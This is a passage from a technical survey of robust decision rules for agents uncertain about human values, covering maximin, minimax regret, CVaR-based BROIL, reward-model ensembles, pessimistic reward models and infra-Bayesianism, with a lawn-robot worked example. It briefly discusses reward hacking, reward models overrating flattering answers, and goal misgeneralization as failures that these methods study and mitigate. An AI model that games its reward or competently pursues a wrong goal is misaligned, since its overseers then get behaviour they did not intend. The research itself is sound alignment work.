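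Syed and Schapire found the same effect in their own game. A designer who doesn't know whether a feature is good or bad can include both the feature and its negation. If the designer does this for every feature, the best worst-case gain over the demonstrator is zero, and Syed and Schapire's method reduces to imitating the demonstrator.

### The choice of baseline

Whether an agent planning for the worst does nothing depends on the baseline against which it measures reward. *Discovering a Set of Policies for the Worst Case Reward* (Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) considers an agent that has no demonstrator and allows every list of weights of length 1 or less. The worst value of a policy is then −‖μ(π)‖, so the agent picks the policy whose list of feature totals, μ(π), has the smallest length. If the features record the share of time spent in each situation, the shares always add up to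 1, and the length is smallest when they are equal. A lawn robot with one feature for each action would therefore cross, go round and stop a third of the time each, but it would always stop if it measured its gain against stopping.

The baseline also matters when the set is small. Adding 20 to every value in column B would not change what the owner or a robot that maximises expected value does. But the worst values would become 10 for crossing, 7 for going round and 3 for stopping, so a maximin robot would cross the lawn instead of stopping.

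*Inverse Reward Design* explains that if the designer shifts each reward function so that the same option is worth zero, a worst-case planner chooses that option unless another is better under every reward function in the set. On the lawn, no action is better than another under both A and B, so the robot chooses whichever action the designer sets to zero.

| Action set to zero | Worst value of crossing | Worst value of going round | Worst value of stopping | Robot's choice |
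|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 0 | −3 | −7 | Cross |
| Go round | −12 | 0 | −4 | Go round |
| Stop | −13 | −1 | 0 | Stop |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points in their lava grids. Giving the starting position zero reward makes the robot tend to stay there when it is very unsure. Giving zero reward to the average behaviour from the designer's original environment makes the robot fall back on what it would have done there. The third option adjusts each reward function for how much reward is available over all possible routes. The original environment worked best, probably because the test grids were similar to it, and the researchers expect the right choice to vary from case to case. Stopping, for example, is reasonable for a robot beside a lawn but would be dangerous for a car in the fast lane of a motorway.

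## Minimising the largest regret instead of the worst outcome

A robot that plans for the worst value behaves differently depending on which action the designer sets to zero. Minimax regret avoids this problem because it compares each action with the best one under the same reward function. Adding 20 to every value in column B raises the best value there by 20, so the regrets stay the same and the robot still goes round.

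### When every option is bad

Suppose the robot considers a third hypothesis, C, that the load broke before the robot set off. Crossing is then worth −19, because it ends the pointless errand soonest, and the other two actions are each worth −20.

| Action | Value if C | Worst value under A, B and C | Regret if C | Largest regret under A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | −19 | −19 | 0 | 13 |
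| Go round | −20 | −20 | 1 | 3 |
| Stop | −20 | −20 | 1 | 7 |

A maximin robot now crosses the lawn to gain one point if C is true, even though this loses 13 points if B is true. A robot that minimises its largest regret still goes round, because going round loses at most one point if C is true.

Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, found a similar contrast in agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar partners. One of their tests is a three-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two cooperators get 4 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Against a partner who always defects, a player can get at most 3 points in total. The maximin policy mostly defects, which guarantees those 3 points but can fall 9 points short of the best possible score against other partners.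 The minimax-regret policy guarantees only 2.26 points, but it never falls more than 3.79 short with any training partner.

### Planning and choosing questions

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, applied the rule to planning with an uncertain reward function. Their set S can come from limits that the user has stated as well as from observed behaviour, and they compare whole policies, with π′ standing for any rival policy:

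choose π to minimise max over R in S of [max over π′ of V(π′, R) − V(π, R)]

If the chosen policy has a largest regret of 3, no other policy can beat it by more than 3 points under any reward function in S.

A maximin planner can work backwards from the end of a task, step by step. Minimising the largest regret this way would let the adversary use a different reward function at each step, which would overstate the regret. Regan and Boutilier instead keep a short list of reward functions and find the policy whose largest regret over that list is smallest. They then search all of S for the reward function under which this policy has the most regret. If that regret is higher than under any reward function on the list, they add the new one and repeat.

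If the list for the lawn starts with only A, the robot plans to cross, which has zero regret under A. The search then finds B, under which crossing has a regret of 13. With both on the list, the robot tosses the weighted coin described earlier, and the largest expected regret is 2.6. The search finds no candidate with a larger expected regret, so the procedure stops.

Finding the policy takes a linear program, which computers solve quickly. The search for the largest regret is much slower because it needs a yes-or-no variable for every action in every situation, and Regan and Boutilier could solve it exactly only for small environments. Allowing fractional values for these variables made the search far faster, with an average error well under 10%. However, the approximate figure can be lower than the true largest regret, so it no longer guarantees a limit on the policy's regret.

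If the largest regret is too high, the agent can ask the user whether a particular reward is at least a certain value. Regan and Boutilier set that value at the middle of the reward's possible range, so either answer halves the range. One strategy is to ask about the reward with the widest range. They found it better to first multiply each width by how often the rewarded action occurs, either in the agent's current policy or in the rival policy that beats it by the most. If neither policy takes an action, its reward doesn't affect that regret, so the agent has no reason to ask about it yet, even if the reward is very uncertain.

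They tested this on 20 random environments with 50 unknown rewards each. On average, the agent had a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions, although the combined width of the ranges was still 68% of its original size. Asking about the widest range instead reduced the combined width to 16%, but the regret fell more slowly. In a second test, an agent divided computing resources between two servers, with 900 combinations of situation and action. The regret fell almost to zero within 200 questions, which covered only 12% of these combinations. When the agent used maximin policies to choose its questions, the questions covered 68%.

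The simulated users always answered correctly. With a real user, a single wrong answer could exclude the true reward function from S, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

### Choosing among rewards that fit the demonstrations

Imitation methods based on IRL usually pick the one reward function under which the demonstrator most outperforms other policies, and then train the agent on it. In *PAGAR*, Zhou and Li (2023) instead keep every reward function under which the demonstrations score above a threshold, and minimise the largest regret over that set. They train a "protagonist" policy, which the agent will use, and an "antagonist" policy, which approximates the best policy under the current reward function. The algorithm repeatedly adjusts the reward function, within the set, to widen the performance gap between the two policies, while the protagonist is trained to narrow it.

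In their illustration, an agent must reach each of two places with probability at least one half within five steps. It succeeds only if it picks a particular first action between 50% and 70% of the time. Standard IRL infers that only one place matters, so the agent always picks that action and reaches the other place less than a quarter of the time. If the threshold is loose enough, the set also contains reward functions that value the other place, and the minimax-regret policy succeeds.

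Zhou and Li prove that this approach avoids failure under certain conditions. Suppose at least one reward function in the set correctly separates success from failure, and every such function scores all successful policies at least g points above all failing ones. A failing policy then has a regret of at least g under each of these functions. If some policy has a regret below g under every reward function in the set, the minimax-regret policy must too, so it can't fail.

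Such a policy is unlikely to exist if the set contains both a reward function and its negation, because no policy does well under both. If the lawn robot considered only A and its negation, it would go round, which is the middle option, because it wouldn't know which extreme the owner prefers. Zhou and Li rely on the demonstrations to exclude negations, which is reasonable only if the demonstrator mostly acts on their own preferences.

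The PAGAR experiments used mazes and simulated robots. With ten demonstrations of each maze task, adding PAGAR to two existing imitation methods reduced the practice the agent needed. It also improved results when the demonstrations came from a simpler maze than the one the agent had to solve.

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use regret to train language models. They assume that the reward model's scores for the possible answers to a prompt may be wrong by up to a fixed total amount. Suppose the reward model scores one answer 2 and another 1, and the total error is at most 2. A language model trained to maximise its worst-case score gives both answers equally often, because in the worst case the answer it gives more often is the one scored too high. A model trained to minimise the largest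 regret gives the higher-scoring answer three times in four. It falls at most 0.75 points short of the best possible result, whereas the even split could fall 1.5 points short.

In their experiments, the regret method peaked at 1.43 on a held-out measure of quality. Two standard methods that treat the reward model as correct reached 1.27 and 1.20. Maximin, which plans for the worst value, reached only 0.79, so its caution led to worse results here than trusting the reward model did.

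### When a wrong goal fits most of the training

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) is about uncertainty over the situations an agent will face, not over a person's values. The agents receive the correct reward throughout training but may still learn to pursue the wrong goal competently, which is called goal misgeneralization. For example, a simulated mouse is rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze, and the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner. A mouse that learns to go to the corner does well in training but ignores the cheese when it is somewhere else.

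The paper proves that training for the highest average return allows this to happen. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, and the two goals conflict in a fraction α of the training mazes. A mouse that always pursues the wrong goal loses at most 1 point in each of those mazes and nothing in the others, so its average return is within α of the best. If training accepts any policy within ε of the best average and α ≤ ε, it may accept this one. For example, with conflicts in 1% of mazes and a tolerance of 2%, training may accept a mouse that always runs to the corner.

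Minimising the largest regret over all possible mazes does rule it out. The mouse can see each maze, so a single policy can be optimal in all of them, which means the largest regret can be reduced to zero. Any policy whose largest regret is within ε of that minimum has regret at most ε in every maze, and therefore in any mixture of mazes it meets after training.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three environments. The standard method, domain randomisation, draws training mazes at random from a fixed mixture. The last column shows how common conflicts had to be in training before this method produced the right goal.

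| Environment | Usual training maze | Maze where the goals conflict | Wrong goal | Share of conflicts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese elsewhere | Reach the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | Collect more keys than the chests need | About 10% |

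The regret-based methods keep a collection of the mazes in which the agent currently has the most regret, and train on those. A mouse that runs to the corner has high regret whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so those mazes build up in the collection. In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods taught the agent the right goal when only 1% of the mazes had a conflict. The best method also makes edited copies of high-regret mazes and calculates regret exactly. It worked in all three environments at every nonzero share of conflict mazes tested, down to one in 100,000. When the original mixture had no conflicts, it could still succeed if the edits were allowed to create them.

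Calculating regret exactly requires a separate program that solves each maze. Without one, the methods estimated the best possible return from the highest return the agent had achieved in that maze. In Keys and Chests, this made the editing method perform worse than domain randomisation. An agent rarely earns a high return by chance when there are few chests, so the estimates of the best possible return and of the regret were both too low.

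In an appendix, Abdel Sadek and colleagues replaced regret with maximin expected value and found that goal misgeneralization remained possible. The adversary then looks for mazes in which the agent earns little, including ones where walls cut off the cheese. No policy can earn anything in those mazes, so the agent learns nothing from them. In Cheese in the Corner, they made up about 80% of the adversary's collection under most training mixtures, compared with 18% or less of the mazes in the original mixtures. Mice trained this way did badly even in ordinary mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that a maximin policy has no incentive to earn more in any maze than the best possible return in the worst one, so an unsolvable maze has the same effect as hypothesis C on the lawn.

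Only part of this carries over to uncertainty about values. The mouse receives a reliable reward for reaching the cheese in exactly the mazes where the goals conflict, but a machine learning a person's values has no such signal. The guarantee is also weaker, because the lawn robot can't see whether A or B is true, and no policy is best under both. When some information is hidden, the paper's bound increases by the lowest maximum regret that any policy can achieve, which is 2.6 on the lawn. The adversary's method of selecting cases is the useful part, because it can find those where a policy that suits one hypothesis does badly under another, without wasting effort on cases where no policy can do well.

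### Menus, scales and computing time

*Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (Hyafil and Boutilier, 2012) measures regret against the best available decision, so adding an option can change the regret of all the others. Suppose the robot could also take a short cut through the flower bed, which is worth 20 under A and −12 under B.

| Action | Regret if A | Regret if B | Largest regret |
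|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 10 | 13 | 13 |
| Go round | 13 | 1 | 13 |
| Stop | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| Flower bed | 0 | 15 | 15 |

The largest regret of going round used to be 3, which was lower than that of crossing. The new option adds 10 points to the regret of both actions under A, so the largest regret of going round rises to 13. The largest regret of crossing comes from B and doesn't change, so the two actions now tie. If the short cut were worth 21 under A, the largest regret of going round would be 14 and the robot would cross the lawn.

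The robot doesn't use the flower bed in either case, and the short cut provides no evidence about whether the owner would prefer it to cross or go round. Under expected value or maximin, the robot might take a new option, but the ranking of the old ones would stay the same. If the robot chooses by tossing a weighted coin, it avoids crossing in this example, but its choice still depends on which options are available. With the short cut worth 20 under A, it would go round five times in nine and otherwise take the flower bed. A designer who uses minimax regret therefore has to decide carefully which actions count as available, including ones the robot will never take.

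Comparing regrets across hypotheses also requires a common scale. In the earlier lawn example, multiplying every value in column B by ten makes the robot stop instead of going round. A hypothesis with enormous stakes can determine the choice under minimax regret, much as a hypothesis under which every option is bad can under maximin.

A person's preferences determine their utilities only up to a choice of zero and unit, so Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, follow the usual convention of setting the best outcome to 1 and the worst to 0. Doing this separately for each column of the original lawn table is the kind of rescaling Armstrong proposed, and it removes the difference in stakes between the two owners. Going round then minimises the robot's largest regret, at about 0.43.

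Braziunas and Boutilier deal with a similar problem within one person's utility function, which they build from several parts. They can't learn how much one part matters compared with another from simple questions about a single part, so they add "anchor" questions about complete outcomes. A designer could similarly put A and B on a common scale by using two outcomes whose difference in value is the same under both hypotheses. The load arriving on time or an hour late might be such a pair, but the designer would have to assume that this difference is the same under both.

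The computation can also be slow. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) prove in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* that finding a single minimax-regret policy for several possible environments is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Planning for one known environment is much easier. Their proof covers policies that use neither randomness nor memory of past events. If the agent may randomise and is unsure only which of a short list of reward functions is correct, Regan and Boutilier's linear program solves the problem. But in value learning, the set of possible reward functions is usually infinite.

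Most practical methods therefore estimate the best achievable value, and a poor estimate can cancel the advantage of using regret. Villin and colleagues also tested their agents in a video game where two cooks make tomato soup. To estimate regret, they had to train an extra policy for each combination of partners. With unfamiliar partners, the maximin policy averaged 196 points and the minimax-regret policy 172. The researchers suspect that their estimates of the best achievable scores were too rough. They had also assumed that no partner could make the agent's actions irrelevant, which rules out the hopeless cases where maximin usually performs poorly.

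## Compromises between the average and the worst case

Maximin and minimax regret ignore how probable each hypothesis in the set is, which is why the maximin robot stops even at a posterior of 0.999. Averaging has the opposite weakness, in that it can risk a large loss for a small average gain. At a posterior of 0.9, the averaging robot crosses, which is 1.5 points better on average than going round but has a one in ten chance of turning out 12 points worse. Several methods between these extremes keep the posterior but give extra weight to the hypotheses under which the chosen action turns out worst.

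### Averaging over the worst few per cent

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average outcome over a stated worst fraction of cases, such as the worst 5%. It comes from finance, and Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, applied it to uncertainty about a demonstrator's reward function. Their method, BROIL, blends it with the ordinary average:

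choose π to maximise λ × mean of V(π, R) + (1 − λ) × CVaR of V(π, R)

The mean and the CVaR are computed over the posterior for the reward function R, which can come from Bayesian IRL. The designer chooses λ, the weight on the mean, between 0 and 1. At 1 the rule is expected value, and at 0 only the CVaR, the average over the worst outcomes, counts.

On the lawn, B has a probability of 10%, so the worst 5% of cases for crossing or going round all come from B.

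| Action | Mean | CVaR, worst 5% | BROIL score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 8 | −10 | 18λ − 10 |
| Go round | 6.5 | 2 | 4.5λ + 2 |
| Stop | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The robot stops if λ is below 0.22, goes round up to 0.89, and crosses above that.

The CVaR also depends on the size of the tail. With a 20% tail, half of the tail comes from A, so the CVaR is 0 for crossing, 4.5 for going round and 3 for stopping, which are the expected values at a posterior of 0.5. In general, the CVaR over a worst fraction t is the lowest expected value an adversary could reach by multiplying each hypothesis's probability by at most 1/t. CVaR is therefore a case of Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, with a credal set built around the posterior. The 1/t limit is also why BROIL can ignore remote possibilities that maximin can't. If B has a probability of 0.001, a 5% tail raises it to at most 0.02, so crossing has a CVaR of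 9.6 and the robot crosses whatever the value of λ.

Posteriors in Bayesian IRL usually come as a list of sampled reward functions, so Brown and colleagues use a formula that works for lists:

CVaR = max over σ of [σ − (1/t) × mean of max(0, σ − V)]

For crossing with t = 0.05, σ = −10 gives −10, while σ = 10 gives 10 − 20 × (0.1 × 20) = −30. The maximum is −10, as in the table. The formula turns the whole problem into a linear program, and a laptop could solve cases with thousands of situations in a few hundred seconds. An older measure, value at risk, is only the cut-off where the tail begins. It is NP-hard to optimise, and it ignores how bad the outcomes are beyond the cut-off. With a 20% tail, the value at risk of crossing is 10, and B has no effect on it.

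### BROIL's two case studies

The first case, which has no demonstrator, is a factory whose machines pass through four stages of ageing. At each stage, the factory can replace parts or do nothing. Replacing parts is expensive. Doing nothing is cheap on average, but its cost is uncertain, with a small chance of a very large bill that grows as the machine ages. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions from the prior and used a 1% tail. At λ = 1, the best policy never replaces parts. At λ = 0, it sometimes replaces them in the second and third stages and always does in the fourth. Intermediate values of λ gave much better results in the tail for a slightly higher average cost.

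In the second case, an agent must reach the exit of a small grid of white and red cells. It sees one demonstration, which keeps to white cells and never visits the top right corner. The agent therefore doesn't know how bad red cells are, or whether to cut through them when it starts in that corner. With 2,000 posterior samples and a 5% tail, an agent that plans for the mean reward takes the short cut through red.

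Surprisingly, BROIL at λ = 0 also takes a short cut, through a single red cell. Some of the sampled reward functions penalize white cells almost as much as red ones, so a long detour can also have a low return. A second version of BROIL replaces V(π, R) with the policy's gain over the demonstrator, and at λ = 0 it avoids red cells entirely. The demonstrator never entered a red cell, so a policy that enters one risks doing worse than the demonstrator.

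The result in the lawn example also depends on the baseline. If the only demonstration shows the owner crossing the lawn, going round scores 3 points less than the demonstration under A and 12 points more under B. Going round now does worst under A, which gives it a CVaR of −3, while stopping has a CVaR of −7. Crossing has a gain of zero under both A and B. A robot using this version crosses at every λ, whereas one using the first version stops when λ is low.

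Brown and colleagues compared both versions of BROIL with a maximin method by Syed and colleagues and with maximum-entropy IRL. The maximin agent avoided red but also tried to match the demonstrator's feature totals, which made it wander before leaving. The maximum-entropy agent also wandered and sometimes crossed red. BROIL had better average and tail performance, but this result is close to guaranteed because the comparison measured performance over the same posterior that BROIL optimises over.

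In a stronger follow-up test, *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extended BROIL to continuous movement, where no linear program is available. A simulated robot had to learn to collect rubbish and keep out of a grey border from only three comparisons between demonstrations. An agent that optimised the mean of the posterior collected 1.6 pieces per run, while BROIL, using the same method to infer the posterior, collected 8.4. The mean reward function valued standing in the white area about as much as picking up rubbish, so the first agent gained little by collecting it. Many individual hypotheses gave the white area a negative value, so an agent that gave those hypotheses extra weight couldn't rely on standing there for reward. Hedging therefore improved performance under the true reward function, although the researchers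 reported results only for the best value of λ, 0.8.

Putting too much weight on the tail made training unstable in a navigation task. The policy trained at λ = 0 therefore did worse on both the average and the tail than the one trained at λ = 0.2.

CVaR has a different use in language models. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes *risk-averse* training as averaging one reward model's scores over the worst-scoring fraction of a model's answers. This guards against occasional bad answers, but gives no protection if the reward model scores bad answers highly.

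### Ensembles of reward models

Developers can allow for errors in a reward model by training an ensemble of reward models and comparing their scores. The scores often differ even when the models are trained on the same data with the same settings. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models this way and got widely different scores for one factual answer about who created Superman.

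An ensemble serves as a rough posterior. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, discuss three common ways to turn its scores into one number:

| Rule | Score for an answer |
|---|---|
| Mean | Average score |
| Worst case | Lowest score |
| Variance penalty | Average score − a constant × variance of the scores |

Unlike BROIL, these rules score each answer separately. Suppose one reward model scores two answers 2 and 0, and another scores them 0 and 2. Each answer's lowest score is 0, so the worst-case rule scores both 0. But a language model that gave each answer half the time would average 1 under both reward models, and BROIL would credit this hedging.

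### An adversary who has to pay

Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from one principle. An adversary may replace the posterior p with any other distribution q over the hypotheses, but pays for the change. The price is k times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p, which is zero when the two are equal and grows as they separate. The effective reward of an answer is what remains after the adversary's best move:

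min over q of [Σ q(h) × r(h) + k × Σ q(h) × log(q(h) ÷ p(h))]

Here r(h) is the answer's reward under hypothesis h. To find the minimum, let Z be the mean of exp(−r/k) under the posterior, and define

q*(h) = p(h) × exp(−r(h)/k) ÷ Z

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(h) = −k log(q*(h) ÷ p(h)) − k log Z. Substituting this for r(h) turns the expression in square brackets into

k × Σ q(h) × log(q(h) ÷ q*(h)) − k log Z

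The first term is k times the divergence of q from q*. It can't be negative, and it is zero only when q = q*. The adversary therefore picks q*, and

effective reward = −k log E[exp(−r/k)]

where E is the average under the posterior. The adversary's choice tilts the posterior towards hypotheses with low rewards, and tilts it further when departing from the posterior is cheap.

| Action | k close to 0 | k = 5 | k very large |
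|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | −10 | 0.75 | 8 |
| Go round | 2 | 6.2 | 6.5 |
| Stop | 3 | 3 | 3 |

When the penalty k for changing the posterior is close to zero, the adversary puts all the probability on the worst hypothesis, and the rule becomes the worst case. If k is very high, the adversary leaves the posterior unchanged and the rule becomes the mean. At k = 5 the robot goes round. The adversary raises the probability of B from 10% to 86% if the robot crosses, but only to 23% if it goes round, because less is at stake. The robot stops for k below about 0.43, goes round for k up to about 16, and crosses above that, so k works much like λ in BROIL.

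The variance penalty is exact if the posterior is a bell curve, in which case the effective reward is the mean minus the variance divided by 2k. The lawn posterior is nothing like a bell curve, and the reward for crossing has a variance of 36. At k = 5 the penalty gives crossing 4.4, far above the correct 0.75. At k = 0.5 it gives −28, although crossing scores no lower than −10 under any hypothesis. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation can fall below the lowest score in the ensemble, but still recommend it as a default. A few reward models give a poor estimate of anything more detailed than a variance, and with five of them even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%.

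Training on human feedback usually includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, generally the language model as it was before this stage. They suggest setting k equal to the strength of that penalty. This saves the designer from choosing a second number, but it is only a convenience. As they acknowledge, the penalty limits how far the language model may move, while k concerns how wrong the reward model might be, and the two need not match.

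Like maximin, the effective reward depends on each hypothesis's zero point. Adding 20 to every value in column B would raise the effective reward at k = 5 to 10 for crossing but only 7.5 for going round, so the robot would cross. For a reward model trained on comparisons, the zero point is arbitrary until the designer sets it.

### An optimistic formula called Bayesian

Hahami and colleagues derive a second formula, which they describe as Bayesian:

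k log E[exp(r/k)]

It raises the reward of uncertain answers. On the lawn at k = 5, crossing is worth about 9.5. This looks odd, because a Bayesian who maximises expected value would give crossing its mean, 8.

The difference comes from control as inference, which treats choosing an action as drawing a conclusion from evidence. This approach defines an event, "this answer was optimal", whose probability is exp(r/k) once the rewards are shifted so that none is above zero. It then computes how likely each answer is, given that the event happened. If r is uncertain, the probability of the event is the average of exp(r/k). The exponential curve bends upwards, so a chance of a higher reward raises this average more than an equal chance of an equally lower reward reduces it.

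Expected utility theory does not require that imagined event. If a designer averages the usual training objective (average reward minus the penalty for leaving the reference model) over the posterior, only the mean of the uncertain reward affects the result. The optimism comes from treating exponentiated reward as a probability, which amounts to risk-seeking. It is not an argument against Bayesian averaging or evidence that a Bayesian agent should seek uncertain answers.

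### Pessimistic reward models in practice

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, build the caution into a single reward model. They start from an ordinary one and train it further to reduce

(score of the policy that exploits it − score of a reference policy) + a constant × error in predicting human judgements

The exploiting policy generates many answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score (best-of-N sampling). The reward model is trained to give these selected answers lower scores, but is penalised if it stops fitting the human judgements. It resembles Hahami and colleagues' adversary, with prediction error as the penalty. The method also scores the policy relative to a reference, so adding a constant to all the reward model's scores makes no difference.

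The researchers trained a small language model to summarise online posts, and another model judged how often its summaries beat human ones.

| Reward model | With a penalty for leaving the reference model | Without the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without the usual penalty, the ordinary reward model led to collapse, but the pessimistic one did not. However, the best pessimistic result was hardly better than the ordinary method with its penalty, and combining the pessimistic model with the penalty was worse than using either alone. Pessimism helped more clearly in best-of-N sampling with 64 candidates, where it raised the win rate from 32.0% to 39.2%.

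Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, also study best-of-N sampling, which tends to get worse as N grows because a larger pool is more likely to contain an answer that the reward model scores too highly. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. Poor predictions indicate an unusual answer, so they subtract a penalty from its score. They trained this network only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With 512 candidates, the share of correct answers was as follows:

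| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

Subtracting the penalty helped on every benchmark. But on the two that the network hadn't trained on, ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer worked best. The reward model was evidently misleading there, and moderate caution only partly corrected for this.

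A compromise sometimes improves reliability but not the average reward. Banerjee and colleagues penalised a language model for departing from its reference model, and made the penalty larger where the reward was more uncertain. For each of seven pairings of language model and reward model, they trained 80 policies with this method and 80 without it. The average reward was statistically the same, but the chance of a policy ending up worse than the reference model fell in every pairing. It fell from 29% to 5% in the best-known setting, which used a real ensemble of ten reward models, but only from 48% to 41% in another.

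Uncertainty about the human model can be included in the same way. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) estimate a reward function together with each annotator's reliability, which can be negative for someone who tends to prefer worse answers. They then choose the answer whose reward has the highest lower confidence bound. This did better than choosing the answer with the highest estimated reward in 17 of 20 comparisons, by at most about 3%, and slightly worse in the other three. The method can distinguish an annotator who prefers worse answers from a reversed reward function only because it fixes in advance how one of the annotators' characteristics affects reliability.

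*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) discounts rewards when the members of an ensemble or the human annotators disagree. It reports a larger effect, 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking, but in gridworlds, which are a simpler setting.

By contrast, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) found worse results with more caution in *Pessimism's Paradox*. They trained a language model on comparisons between answers at three levels of caution, where more caution meant staying closer to a reference model, then trained each version further against an ensemble of three reward models. The gap between measured and true performance, added up over this second stage, was 31 for the least cautious version, 43 for the middle one and 146 for the most cautious. This is weak evidence, because three results fall into increasing order by chance one time in six. The proposed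 explanation is that caution leaves the model with less varied answers to improve on. This fits poorly, because the three versions started the second stage with almost the same variety. Staying close to a reference model is also a different kind of caution from giving extra weight to the bad end of a posterior.

### Errors that every hypothesis shares

All these methods treat disagreement between hypotheses as the sign of danger. If every reward model in an ensemble overrates long or flattering answers, the variance between their scores is small and even the lowest score is too high. Hahami and colleagues cite findings by Eisenstein and colleagues that the models in an ensemble can share failures, and that taking the lowest score can do worse than taking the mean when the ensemble is small or its members are too alike.

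Experiments can easily hide this problem. In six of Banerjee and colleagues' seven pairings, a language model supplied a range for each score, and the researchers defined the true reward as the middle of that range. The scores were therefore right on average by construction. Xu and colleagues' guarantee likewise assumes that their reward model can represent the true reward function.

An agent that works with a sample of hypotheses can also miss one. Suppose the lawn robot draws five reward functions from its posterior, which gives A a probability of 0.9. There is a 59% chance that all five are A. Crossing is then worth 10 under every sampled function, so its mean, minimum and average over any tail are all 10, its variance is zero, and the robot crosses under every rule in this section. Drawing more samples solves this problem only if the posterior itself is reasonable. When the owner crosses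 ten mornings in a row out of habit, the attentive model gives B a probability of about one in 3.5 billion. Even 2,000 samples would almost certainly not include B, and without it no choice of λ or k would stop the robot from crossing.

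## Infra-Bayesianism: sets of probabilities in place of one

Giving extra weight to the worst possibilities in its posterior can't help a robot if none of its hypotheses is true. This is the normal situation for a robot that deals with people, because people are too complicated for it to describe exactly and act partly in response to what they expect it to do. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory by the researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel of how an agent can still learn and act well in such a world. The agent's hypotheses describe only part of the world, and it plans for the worst about the rest.

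### Why a better prior is not enough

In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025), Brittany Gelb calls an environment non-realizable if the agent does not or cannot consider it possible when it starts learning. Non-realizability is another name for misspecification, which Kosoy thinks is unavoidable. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Kosoy argued that an agent has to work with many hypotheses at once, so each must be simpler to compute than the agent itself. The real world contains the agent, and often other agents as complex as it is, so none of the agent's hypotheses can describe the world exactly.

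A Bayesian agent's mistake about one part of the world can also spoil what it learns about another. Suppose an agent watches a sequence of bits that are all 0, and starts with two hypotheses it considers equally likely. Under the first, every even-numbered bit is 0 and each odd-numbered bit is 1 with probability 0.9. Under the second, every bit is a fair coin toss. Each pair of zeros has a probability of 0.1 under the first hypothesis and 0.25 under the second, so each pair multiplies the odds for the second by 2.5. After ten pairs, the agent favours the second hypothesis by almost 10,000 to 1, and so believes the even bits are random although every one of them has been 0. The first hypothesis was right about the even bits but lost because it was wrong about the odd ones. Kosoy makes the general point in Filan's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022).

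*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the similar example of a household robot that cleans and cooks around people. Ordinary probabilities work fairly well for the robot's own movements and the objects it handles, but not for the people, whose behaviour may depend on their earlier dealings with the robot in ways that are hard to predict.

### Hypotheses that leave something open

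In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis is a credal set, which is a convex set of probability distributions. Convex means that the set contains every mixture of its members. For example, the hypothesis that every even-numbered bit is 0 is the set of all distributions that make this certain, whatever they imply about the odd-numbered bits. The agent values a plan by its lowest expected reward over the set, which is Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. Appel and Kosoy, who first set out the theory in the posts *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020) under the user names Diffractor and Vanessa, call the imaginary adversary who picks the worst distribution Murphy.

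Averaging over the set would defeat its purpose. The average is a single distribution that makes definite predictions about the odd bits, and those predictions can be wrong in the same way as the ones that misled the Bayesian agent.

The agent has many such hypotheses. If it gives each credal set Ψᵢ a prior weight wᵢ, the value of an action a is

Σ wᵢ × min over μ in Ψᵢ of E_μ[V(a)]

where E_μ is the average under the distribution μ. The agent therefore plans for the worst within each hypothesis and averages across them. Suppose the lawn robot gives weight v to the hypothesis that A has a probability of exactly 0.9, and weight 1 − v to a hypothesis that leaves the owner's wishes completely open. Crossing scores 8v − 10(1 − v), going round scores 6.5v + 2(1 − v), and stopping scores 3. These are the scores that BROIL gave with a 5% tail, with v in place of λ, so the robot crosses only if v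 is above 0.89. Here the number has a clearer meaning than it had in BROIL: it is the designer's confidence that the posterior can be trusted.

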